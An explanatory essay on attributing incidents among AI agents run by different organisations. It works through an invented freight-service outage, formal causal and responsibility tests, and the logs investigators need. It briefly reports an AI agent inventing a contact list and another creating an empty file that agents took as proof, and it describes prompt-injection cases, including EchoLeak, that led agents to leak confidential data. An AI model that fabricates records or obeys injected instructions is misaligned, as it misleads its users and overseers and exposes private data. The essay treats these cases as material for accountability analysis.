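# Attributing incidents among interacting AI agents when records are missing

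## Which agent caused it, and who answers for it

Incident attribution means establishing what caused an incident and who must answer for it. For a single AI system, this mostly means reading that system's logs. It is much harder when AI agents from several organisations act in the same market, network or software service, because the harm can result from interactions between agents that often nobody recorded.

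In an invented case, a retailer, a wholesaler and a manufacturer each run an AI agent that books lorry space through the same online freight service. The service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and each customer has agreed to send no more than 500. One morning a carrier withdraws a route. Within minutes each agent is sending 400 requests a minute, the service receives 1,200, and it stops working. For two hours nobody can book anything, and goods miss their ships. Each firm then checks its own log and finds nothing unusual. Its agent looked for lorry space, stayed under its limit, and began to get error messages at 9.14.

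The retailer's agent holds slots while it compares prices and then releases them, as the service allows. The other two agents search again whenever the list of free slots changes. The three logs fit two explanations of that morning equally well. All three agents may have reacted separately to the missing route. Or each slot that the retailer's agent released may have set off another round of searching by the other two, and the missing route may have had little to do with it.

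### Agents, parties and traces

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to define an agent, so a model that answers one prompt and stops does not count. (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.) Many instances of one design can run at once, each with its own context and behaving as a separate agent. "The retailer's agent" may therefore be forty agents, only one of which did anything unusual.

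The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the retailer. The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use. If the retailer runs the agent itself, it is both principal and deployer. If it hires a logistics company to run the agent, the logistics company is the deployer and the retailer remains the principal. Responsibility can be divided further. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, where different actors may be responsible for the model, the application built on it and the settings that the user controls.

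The freight service is a shared environment, meaning a market, network or service in which agents of different principals affect one another. The outage is an incident, meaning an event in which the operation of AI systems leads to harm or to the failure of something people rely on. Afterwards, each firm consulted a trace, the step-by-step record of one run with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and times. Nobody in the freight case has what Reid and colleagues call a system trace, which combines the traces of all the agents with the messages between them.

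### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks "who did this?" after such an outage usually wants to know which agent or agents caused it (causal attribution), whose agents they were and which person or organisation is answerable for them (principal attribution), and who deserves blame, morally or in law. The subject here is causal attribution, and the other two questions are included because they partly depend on it.

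An investigator may learn which agent caused an incident without learning who answers for it, or the reverse. Suppose the freight service traces the whole surge to a single access key. It may still not know whose agent used the key. Reid and colleagues list the usual reasons: several principals share one set of credentials, an agent serves many users and nobody logs which user each task was for, or the organisation's identity system never tied the agent to an answerable person. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a further obstacle when the incident involves more than one organisation. The harmed party has seen the agent's behaviour, and the vendor has detailed logs that would identify the account, but the vendor has no efficient way to find the right run among the many sessions in progress at the time. The paper concedes that human attackers pose the same difficulty. Conversely, the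 freight service may know from its contracts exactly who the three principals are and still be unable to decide between the two stories.

Blame needs ingredients that no trace contains. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) shows this rather clearly, because it tries to make responsibility computable. It uses a look-up table to connect each component that contributed to a harm with the party responsible for that component. It then scores each party *p* for a harm *ω* along several dimensions of responsibility *d*ₖ, with every score R[*p*, *ω*, *d*ₖ] between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into one number:

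ρ(*p*, *ω*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ R[*p*, *ω*, *d*ₖ]

The weights *w*ₖ are positive, add up to 1, and express how much each dimension matters in the setting. Somebody has to choose them, and two careful people who have identical traces and agree on every event could choose different weights and reach different verdicts.

Blame can also shift while the causal finding stays the same. If the retailer had let its agent hold and release slots without limit, and that policy could be shown to be negligent, more of the blame might fall on the retailer, as *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for incidents of this general kind. Blame can also fall on the wrong party. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of human operators who absorb liability for failures they could not have prevented.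 *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party by default, then asks who is at fault when someone else made the request. That default is convenient because it lets everyone skip the causal question, but it is hard to justify holding the retailer to account for an outage if its agent made no difference to it.

### Deployment data and interaction data

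To determine which agent caused an incident, an investigator needs both deployment data and interaction data. Deployment data record which agents were running, when, in what version and configuration, and for whom. Interaction data record what the agents sent to one another and did to the shared environment, and in what order.

Suppose the freight investigator has no deployment data. The service's log lists access keys, and one of the keys belongs to a logistics company that runs agents for a dozen clients. The investigator cannot tell whether three agents or thirty were in the service that morning, or whether one of them switched to a new version the night before. Nor can the investigator test a client's claim that its agent was switched off at 9.14. The rest of the investigation therefore starts without a definite list of suspects, and narrowing down the suspects is a separate problem when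 agents carry no identifiers.

Suppose the deployment data are perfect but the interaction data are missing, because the service kept only a total per customer per minute. The investigator knows the three agents, their versions and their principals, but nobody can determine whether the retailer's agent released a slot just before each burst of searching by the other two. No amount of detail about the agents themselves can rule out either explanation.

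Even a fairly good log can lack interaction data. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A hands a task to agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. An auditor finds B's call in the log, but no sign that A started the task or that the system chose the add-on at runtime. The paper proposes to measure such gaps by the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, and by how far back the recovered chains reach on average. Both measures suit agents that delegate to one another. The freight agents instead influenced one another through a list of free slots, so each firm could score perfectly on its own chains without explaining the outage. For such joint behaviour, the paper says that the auditor has to recover part of the interaction network rather than a single chain, which is much more demanding.

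### Three ways causal attribution fails

Reid and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by which causal attribution can fail:

- *Traceability*: the record of the chain of events is incomplete or in fragments.
- *Classification*: the record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify. (The decisive step is the earliest one after which the failure could no longer be avoided.)
- *Diffuse causation*: there is no decisive step, because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable.

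They add that a diffuse harm can be attributed only to the whole group of agents that took part, whereas better records would fix failures of traceability and classification. This is clearly right for traceability but puzzling for classification, since they have just defined a classification failure as one in which the record is already complete.

A case from their own report shows how hard it can be to identify the decisive step. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies share chat and files. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told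 them it was not there. The error began with o3, but at that point anyone could still have pointed out that there was no list. The empty file made the belief much harder to shake. The humans' corrections came later still, and heeding them would have saved most of the wasted time. The sequence of events is not in dispute, so more log entries of the same kind would not settle which step was decisive.

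A record may show everything the agents did but not how they interpreted their inputs. Reid and colleagues recommend, among other controls, logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. This would help in some cases, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the report that a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on. Attribution has so far been difficult even with full logs. Nugteren cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which a leading model of the time, working from failure logs, named the right agent in only about half of the cases. Better records therefore fix failures of traceability, but they fix failures of classification only some of the time.

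Reid and colleagues illustrate diffuse causation with a case similar to the freight one. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid software service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, and the credits run out early, which also stalls the agents that used little. In the freight case, if the three agents reacted separately to the missing route, a perfect record would show each sending 400 permitted requests a minute. If any one of them were removed, the service could handle the remaining 800. All three therefore count as causes under the simple test "would it have happened without this agent?", and formal causal tests have to address that. A larger instance is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of value on US stock markets. Nugteren traces the start to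 a single sell order and adds that no individual system malfunctioned. The crash had an identifiable trigger but no agent at fault, which suggests that the line between a decisive step and a diffuse cause is less sharp than the three-part list implies.

Records still matter when causation is diffuse. Attributing an outcome to the participating agents together requires deployment data showing which agents participated. Concluding that no step was decisive requires a record of the whole course of events, because an investigator who has half the interaction data and sees no decisive step cannot tell whether there was none or whether it fell in the missing half. In the freight case, all three firms have an interest in calling the outage nobody's fault in particular, and nobody can contradict them without the service's request-by-request log.

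### How the evidence shrinks from one setting to the next

How much of this evidence exists depends largely on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They offer this as an analytical framework and do not test it against incidents, few of which are on record. In conversations with industry up to mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design and that most failures companies discover internally go unreported.

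Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. Information about an incident is still spread across many agents' contexts, but the organisation can require every agent to log its actions, give each instance its own identifier and link each identifier to a named person. If deployment or interaction data are missing, the organisation failed to collect them. A company may wrongly believe that it governs every agent involved if, for example, it built its customer-service system for human customers but some of them send their own agents.

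Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under rules that the participants negotiate or a platform sets. The freight service is an example. Each organisation can have excellent logs of its own agents, but those logs stay inside the organisation, and an investigator cannot join them unless the participants have built a common identity scheme and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Reid and colleagues also want each participant to cryptographically sign its own portion of the record, though they caution that a signature proves only that the participant committed itself to the accuracy of the entry, not that the action took place. An investigator therefore has to rely partly on the word of the firms under investigation. Nugteren notes that where the rules do not require any sharing, each provider can report only what it observes in its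 own logs, and no authority receives a complete account.

*Open environments* have no common authority, and deployment data are the first records to be lost. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but an agent hosted on a private machine has no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel its owner to register it. An agent that has caused trouble can also return under a new name, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of parties involved. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to Reid and colleagues, who read the gap as some evidence of fabricated identities. Interaction data become less useful too, since a log entry is of little use for attribution until someone can tie it reliably to the agent that produced it. *A Pragmatic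 View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an AI that causes harm and has no identifiable human owner. In such a case, investigators may identify the agent that caused the harm and still have nobody to ask for the rest of the records.

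## Tests for whether one agent caused the harm

Even with complete deployment and interaction data, an investigator needs a rule for determining the cause from the records. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and they give different results even for very simple incidents. Suppose a service fails whenever its total load exceeds 75 units. Agents A, B and C, acting for three different principals, send it 50, 40 and 30 units, bringing the load to 120, and the service fails. The investigator knows who ran each agent, how much each one sent and in what order.

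### Taking away one agent at a time

Under the but-for test, long used in law, an action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The load would have been 70 without A, and the service would not have failed. It would have been 80 without B and 90 without C, and the service would have failed at either load, so only A is a but-for cause.

This result is directly useful for preventing a repeat, since stopping A would have been enough, while stopping only B or only C would not have helped. But it is an odd account of what happened, because A's 50 units could not have brought the service down without B's or C's. Neither B nor C counts as a cause, because the other's units would have been enough when added to A's. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that the agents together did more than the harm required, so removing one contribution may not prevent it.

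The test can also be negative for every agent. If A's principal had run two copies of its agent, each sending 25 units, removing either copy would still have left 95 units. No single agent would then be a but-for cause, even though the service would have received the same load.

### Causes that depend on a contingency

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed an account of causation that copes with overdetermination. They describe an incident by variables and by structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Here the variables are the three loads *a*, *b* and *c* and the outcome *F*, and one equation is enough:

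*F* = 1 (failure) if *a* + *b* + *c* > 75, and *F* = 0 otherwise

To find out what would have happened, the investigator changes a variable's value and solves the equation again. The but-for test changes only one agent's load. Halpern and Pearl also let the investigator first suppose that some other variable had a different value, which they call a contingency. If C had sent nothing, A and B would still have brought the service down with 90 units, but A alone would have sent only 50. B is therefore a cause under the contingency that C is absent, and C is likewise a cause under the contingency that B is absent. A is a cause without any contingency.

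A test must limit which contingencies it allows, or almost anything counts as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy is not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Supposing that Billy had not thrown correctly makes Suzy a cause, but supposing that Suzy had not thrown wrongly makes Billy one too. Halpern and Pearl added conditions to exclude Billy, but critics kept finding counterexamples.

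Halpern's 2015 version is simpler and stricter. The investigator may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. A set of actions is then a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome and changing any smaller set within it would not. B's load alone is not a cause, because A and C still add up to 80 units, but the loads from B and C together are, because only A's 50 units remain without them. The incident therefore has two causes, which are A's load and the combined loads from B and C. B and C are each "part of a cause", and Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often such a part. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under this version is a cause under both earlier versions, so the stricter version never adds a suspect.

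This reasoning does not remove contributors from the list merely because others also contributed, but the list depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose the loads arrived in the order A, B, C, and the service went down at 90 units, before C's requests reached it. C is now in Billy's position. In a model that contains only the total load, C remains part of a cause. A finer model can include a variable for whether C's requests brought down a service that was still running. They did not, so when the investigator holds that variable at "no", B becomes a cause on its own and C is no longer part of one. Neither model contains a false statement. Halpern and Pearl openly accept that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a particular model.

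### Degrees of responsibility

So far each agent either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a matter of degree, because a voter in an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 election. They count *k*, the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's own action critical, and define its degree of responsibility as

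1 / (*k* + 1)

In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already critical, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other people have to switch sides before one vote becomes critical, so the degree is 1/6 (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*). In the load example, A is already critical and scores 1. B and C each become critical after one change, the removal of the other, so each scores 1/2.

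These scores show how close each agent came to deciding the outcome alone. They are a bad basis for dividing a repair bill, because they add up to 2 and because B and C score the same although B sent a third more than C. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability. The degree of responsibility also ignores what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear given its information. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live round, but none of them knows which, the one with the live round has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, if C had good reason to think the service was almost empty, its blame would be close to zero while its responsibility stayed at 1/2.

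### Arrival order and the Shapley value

The main benchmarks for debugging multi-agent systems rely on the decisive-step rule, which attributes a failure to the agent whose step made the failure unavoidable. If the loads arrive one after another and stay on the service, the decisive step is the arrival that takes the total past 75.

| Order of arrival | Load after each arrival | Decisive agent |
|---|---|---|
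| A, B, C | 50, 90, 120 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 80, 120 | C |
| B, A, C | 40, 90, 120 | A |
| B, C, A | 40, 70, 120 | A |
| C, A, B | 30, 80, 120 | A |
| C, B, A | 30, 70, 120 | A |

The decisive step is very useful to an engineer because it marks the last moment at which refusing a request would have saved the service. But which agent gets blamed is partly luck. A sends the same 50 units in every row and avoids blame because its request arrives first, which may depend on a few milliseconds of network delay.

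The answer also depends on which task each agent was assigned. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as recoverable as long as a later component has the task of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through, the checker's step is the decisive one. So if the service had a gatekeeper whose task was to refuse any load above 75, the gatekeeper's failure would be decisive in all six rows.

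One way to remove the luck is to average over the orders. A is decisive in four of the six, B in one and C in one, which gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These are also the agents' Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain or cost among the participants. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the agents in a group *S* would bring the service down by themselves and 0 if they would not. With *n* agents in all, the value for agent *i* is

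*φᵢ* = Σ (|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves *i* out. The square bracket equals 1 exactly when *i* tips the load over the limit. The fraction in front of it is the share of all arrival orders in which the members of *S*, and nobody else, come before *i*. For A, the bracket is 1 when B alone has arrived (1/6 of the orders), when C alone has arrived (1/6) and when both have (1/3), and the total is 2/3. In this example the Shapley value is therefore the decisive-step rule averaged over all orders.

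Shapley values suit the division of a bill because they always add up to the whole, but they ignore the actual order of events. If the log shows that the order was A, B, C, then five of the six orders in the average never happened, and an investigator needs a good reason to count them, such as that the order was an accident or that the loads arrived together. The result also depends on how the investigator counts agents. If two copies replace A, at 25 units each, any three of the four agents overload the service and no two do, so each has a value of 1/4. The share of A's principal falls from 2/3 to 1/2 although the load is unchanged. An investigator can undo this only by grouping the copies under their principal, which requires deployment data that link the copies to that principal.

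### What "without A" means

All the results so far compare what an agent did with a baseline in which it sent nothing. Other baselines are at least as reasonable. Without A, its principal might have hired a different agent for the same job. If that substitute had also sent more than 5 units, the service would still have gone down, so A would not be a but-for cause against that baseline. This is the comparison to use in a dispute over whether A was a worse product than its rivals.

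A third possibility is the same agent behaving properly, as judged by a standard such as a limit that each customer agreed to. The table shows what happens under two sets of limits, with each set adding up to 75 units.

| Each agent compared with | But-for cause | Smallest joint cause | Shapley values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending nothing | A | B and C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Keeping to 25 units each | none | A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
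| Keeping to limits of 50, 15 and 10 | none | B and C | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

With equal limits, all three agents sent too much. If only A had kept to 25 units, the load would still have been 95; it falls to 75 only if all three keep to 25. In the last row, A's principal has paid for 50 units and A sent exactly 50, so correcting A's conduct changes nothing. A, which was the only but-for cause at the start, is now not part of any cause. B and C, which were not but-for causes, are part of a cause in every row.

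### Whether the norms do all the work

One could object that causal tests only restate a moral or legal judgement in causal terms. A limit of 25 units is a term in a contract, and the choice of baseline seems to determine which agent is blamed. The theory of causation itself offers support for this objection. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) discusses pairs of cases whose structural equations have the same form, although the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. He concludes that there must be more to causality than the equations, and adds a ranking of how normal different situations are, so that comparisons with very abnormal situations no longer count. But somebody has to decide what is normal, and for an AI agent that will often mean what it was permitted to do.

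Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) reply in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*. They concede that people disagree about causes even when they agree on all the equations, and there is experimental evidence of this. But a suitable choice of variables can represent each competing judgement in the same framework. Others can then inspect the norms, which are expressed in the variables, the values each variable may take and the baseline. Once investigators fix these, they can calculate the rest. Two investigators who disagree about whether A was entitled to its 50 units can still agree on every row of the last table.

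The reply seems to answer the charge of concealment, provided that investigators state their baseline, but the verdict still depends on norms. Even comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent is not neutral, because it treats the agent's mere presence as the thing in question, which suits an intruder better than a paying customer. Investigators can run the tests against every baseline that the parties could reasonably defend. If the answer is the same each time, the choice of norm made no difference. Otherwise, the dispute is about entitlements, and more log analysis will not resolve it.

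### Agents that act in sequence

Each agent in the load example acts only once, but real agents act many times and respond to one another. An action that looks bad in isolation may then be a sensible response to what another agent did. Three researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems have tried to extend the tests to such cases.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from a team of agents with a common goal. Their baseline is the best that the team could have achieved, and the blame to distribute is the gap between that and what it did achieve. Among the properties they ask of a blame measure are these:

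- *Efficiency*: the agents' shares add up to the whole gap. (A weaker property, *validity*, requires only that they do not exceed it.)
- *Symmetry*: agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- *Invariance*: an agent that makes no difference in any combination gets none.
- *Contribution monotonicity*: an agent's blame depends only on the differences it makes, and does not fall when they grow.
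- *Performance monotonicity*: an agent does not get more blame for switching to conduct that leaves the team equally well or better off, as long as the others behave as before.

The Shapley value is the only measure that has efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. But it lacks performance monotonicity, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no measure can combine that property with efficiency, symmetry and invariance.

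The Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for adapting to a bad partner, even when adapting improves the result. In a small example, two agents share a delivery queue, and 10 parcels get through if both take turns. Agent 2 instead pushes in, and if agent 1 still takes turns, none get through. Agent 1 also has a slow private channel that delivers 4 parcels whatever agent 2 does. The Shapley value averages the gain from correcting an agent's conduct over the two orders in which the agents could be corrected. If agent 1 took turns, correcting it first gains 4 parcels and correcting it after agent 2 gains nothing, so its blame is 2. If agent 1 used the private channel, correcting it first gains nothing and correcting it after agent 2 raises deliveries from 4 to 10, so its blame is 3.

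The but-for test can be turned into a quantity by blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. This measure avoids that problem but creates others. In an experiment with four agents, it assigned more than the total blame when any single agent could have put things right, and none when it took two. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation, which never assigns more than the total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but usually leaves some of the blame unassigned. They also require *Blackstone consistency*, which means that no agent should get more blame just because the investigator does not fully know how the agents choose their actions. One way to meet this requirement is to calculate an agent's blame under every plausible account of the agents' conduct and take the lowest figure.

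*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses agents with partial information. It uses a standard mathematical model in which each agent sees only part of the situation and acts on what it has observed so far, called its information state. To test whether an action caused the harm, the investigator changes the action and replays the episode with the same chance events, while the agents respond to the new situation as they would have done.

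The but-for test and Halpern's 2015 definition both give strange results when an agent that had not acted at first would have done so later. Suppose that an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have done so a minute later if the glass had still been clean. Removing the first poisoning does not change the outcome, so the smallest but-for cause consists of poisoning the glass and then *not* poisoning it. Software agents that retry after a failed request raise the same difficulty. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have faced the same information state in the imagined replay. The assassin's second decision does not meet this condition, so it becomes part of the contingency.

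A second puzzle concerns an agent that others watch. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the 2015 definition, the investigator may hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed. The victim would then have lived if the bodyguard had treated the wine instead, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of death, but the assassin would actually have switched to the water. Adding a ranking of normal situations does not help, because then nobody counts as a cause, not even the assassin. The 2022 paper solves this by requiring that the cause and its contingency together contain nothing superfluous, which leaves only the poisoning as a cause.

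These corrections matter in practice, at least in a card game. Triantafyllou and colleagues had two simulated agents play as a team and examined 250 games that the team failed to win. In the version with 12 actions per game, the 2015 definition wrongly treated at least 2 actions as parts of causes in most games, and the but-for test did so for at least 3. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure. Even with a complete record, one short game that ended in a draw had 19 different combinations of causes and contingencies, and most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the measure included more of that detail.

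The researchers knew every chance event and every agent's decision rule, which nobody will know after a real incident. Their method also searches through all possible alternatives. Even with perfect knowledge of the past, different models can fit the same behaviour but give different results on replay. Replaying is harder still with agents built on language models because, as Reid and colleagues point out, runs that start from the same state do not always end the same way. An investigator who changes one action and reruns the system may need many repetitions, and the result will be a probability.

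### When the whole set is the answer

If the three agents in the freight outage reacted separately to the withdrawn route, no test can distinguish them. All three are but-for causes, each with a Shapley value of 1/3, if the baseline is sending nothing, but none is a cause if the baseline is keeping to the agreed limit, because none exceeded it. The right finding is then that the three agents caused the outage together. If the retailer's agent instead prompted the other two to search, the agents' roles are no longer symmetric, because removing that agent would also have removed much of the others' traffic.

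When many agents are involved, each one's share of responsibility becomes very small. Suppose 1,000 agents each place one unit of load on a service that fails above 750. No agent is a but-for cause. Any 250 of them form a joint cause, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/250, and each has a Shapley value of 1/1,000. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which this could happen. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large number of buying agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the seller to raise its price, and the buyers all move to the next seller, which does the same. Each buying agent is looking for a good deal for its user, and removing any one of them would have no measurable effect on the market.

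Attribution to the whole set is correct when swapping any two of its members would not change the verdict under any defensible baseline. The original load example does not qualify because A differs from B and C under most baselines, and calling the failure collective would hide that. The set also need not include every agent that was present. If a fourth agent had sent 5 units to the service alongside A, B and C, its 5 units would not have taken any combination of the others' loads past 75, so it would not be part of any cause.

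When investigators find that the agents caused the harm collectively, they turn to whatever the agents had in common, such as a price signal or a set of limits, and to the people who control it. For systems that one organisation runs, Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which roles are accountable, so that accountability does not depend entirely on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. In the freight case, the obvious candidate is whoever agreed to limits that add up to 1,500 requests a minute for a service that can handle 1,000.

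## The records an investigation needs

The causal tests assume that the investigator knows how much each agent sent, in what order and within which limits. After a real incident, the investigator has to get these facts from logs that several organisations kept for their own purposes, if they kept any. The logs to request depend on what could have gone wrong in and around each agent, so it helps to start with one agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the possible causes of an incident involving one agent and the records that would test for each, drawing on methods from aviation and other fields that investigate accidents routinely.

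### Causes and records for a single agent

Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a causal chain, with three kinds of cause along it:

- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs: its training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text and commands between model, user and tools).
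- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use: an unclear task, a tool that refuses requests, a web page with false or malicious content.
- *Cognitive errors* are the visible slips closest to the harm. The agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice badly. The label describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

A single failure can involve all three. Suppose an agent sends private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so. The scaffolding failed to filter the page, the page was malicious, and the agent treated the text as a command. Each problem suggests a different repair, often by a different organisation. Ezell and colleagues say that system and context sometimes overlap, and recommend using whichever label makes the repair easier to see.

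They also sort the records into three categories. *Activity logs* contain all inputs and outputs of the model and each scaffolding component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers. *System documentation and access* covers the exact version and settings, the change history and, for severe incidents, supervised access so that investigators can rerun the episode. *Tool information* covers which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, what errors they returned and their state before, during and after use.

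Different causes leave evidence in different records. Change logs and system documents help identify only system factors. Tool information, user prompts and the outside content the agent read help identify only contextual factors. Evidence of cognitive errors is mainly in the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the times and identifiers attached to them. Settings and system access also help investigators identify these errors, mostly by letting them rerun the agent. A company that documents its agents well but deletes their traces may therefore be able to explain why such agents tend to fail, but not why one of them failed in a particular incident.

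Public information is not enough to explain EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. As Ezell and colleagues point out, the public advisories establish that the scaffolding did not stop the instructions, but not whether Copilot mistook them for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to determine which happened, and even those might not be enough, because a model's written reasoning is not always reliable.

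### What several agents add

In this framework, another organisation's agent would appear only as part of the context. When several agents may have caused the harm together, the investigator needs comparable records for all of them, and records of what connected them.

Each running instance needs its own identifier, linked to a record of its start and stop times, principal, version and permissions. If forty instances share an access key, the key can't show which one acted. The record should include the permissions in force at the time of the incident, because the verdict can depend on what an agent was entitled to do, and the original contract won't show a limit that somebody raised the night before. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) also propose keeping organisational records of such changes, such as which safeguards were in place and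 who had to approve a modification.

For each message, the investigator needs the sender, the receiver, the content and the times of sending and receipt. But any influence between the freight agents ran through the list of free slots, so the investigator also needs a record of that list's state. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after an agent uses it. Before-and-after snapshots from one agent are not enough for a shared list, because other agents can change it between snapshots.

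The freight service could instead number every version of the list and record which version each agent last received. If the wholesaler's agent started searching just after it received the version in which the retailer's slot reappeared, it could have been reacting to the release. The causal tests would still be needed to determine whether it would have searched anyway.

| Question | Record that answers it | Usual holder | What cannot be decided without it |
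|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents were running? | List of instances with start and stop times | Each deployer | Whether the list of suspects is complete |
| For whom, and with what permissions? | Principal and permissions of each instance | Deployer and principal | Who answers for the agent, and whether it exceeded its limits |
| Had the agent changed? | Version, settings and change log | Provider and deployer | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
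| What did it have in front of it when it acted? | Prompts, tool results and reasoning trace | Provider or deployer, depending on who hosts it | Whether it misread its inputs or received bad ones |
| What passed between agents? | Sender, receiver, content and times of each message | Each end, and any service that relays the messages | Whether one agent's message prompted another's action |
| What did they change in common? | Numbered versions of the shared state, with each read and write | Operator of the shared environment | Whether agents influenced one another without messages |
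| Did a tool fail? | Tool version, errors and state | Operator of the tool | Whether the fault lay outside all the agents |
| What came first? | Sequence numbers and measured clock errors | Keeper of each log | Which event could have caused which |

No single organisation holds enough of the records an investigation needs. Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about detecting incidents, because partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers can each hold some of the signs. They add that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply. In the freight case, the record that would show which of the two explanations is right belongs to the freight service, which runs none of the three agents and may never have had a reason to keep it.

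### Joining the logs

An investigator who has collected all the logs still needs a way to match their entries. The retailer's log may list its agent as "booker 17" while the freight service's log contains only an access key. If the agent presents its instance identifier with every request and the service records it, the investigator can match the two entries directly. Otherwise, the investigator has to match them by time and amount, which will be ambiguous when many instances are doing the same thing.

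When one agent hands work to another, a common reference can connect the steps. The agent that starts a task creates a random reference and attaches it to its requests. Every recipient writes the reference into its own log, notes which step the request came from, and passes both on with any further request. In the delegation example from *Auditable Agents*, this would let an auditor connect agent A to the sensitive data that an outside service returned to B's add-on. If one participant drops the reference, it can no longer connect later steps to earlier ones. When agents influence each other through a shared list, there is no handoff to carry a reference, so an auditor has to use the version numbers to connect the steps.

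Clocks cause trouble even when every identifier matches. Suppose the investigator merges two entries from the morning of the outage:

| Logged time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9.12.05 | Wholesaler's log | Wholesaler's agent starts a new search |
| 9.12.07 | Retailer's log | Retailer's agent releases a slot |

According to the logs, the search began two seconds before the release, so the release cannot have caused it. But if the wholesaler's clock was four seconds slow and the retailer's was right, the search really began at 9.12.09, two seconds after the release, and the release could have caused it. Nobody would have falsified anything, and both logs would still be internally consistent.

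If two clocks may be wrong by up to *e*₁ and *e*₂ seconds in either direction, the logged times *t*₁ and *t*₂ establish the order only when

|*t*₁ − *t*₂| > *e*₁ + *e*₂

If two clocks are each accurate to within three seconds, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only when their timestamps differ by more than six seconds. Software agents can react much faster than that. Organisations can synchronise their clocks to a common source and log the remaining error, which an investigator can then use to correct the timestamps, or at least as a margin of error.

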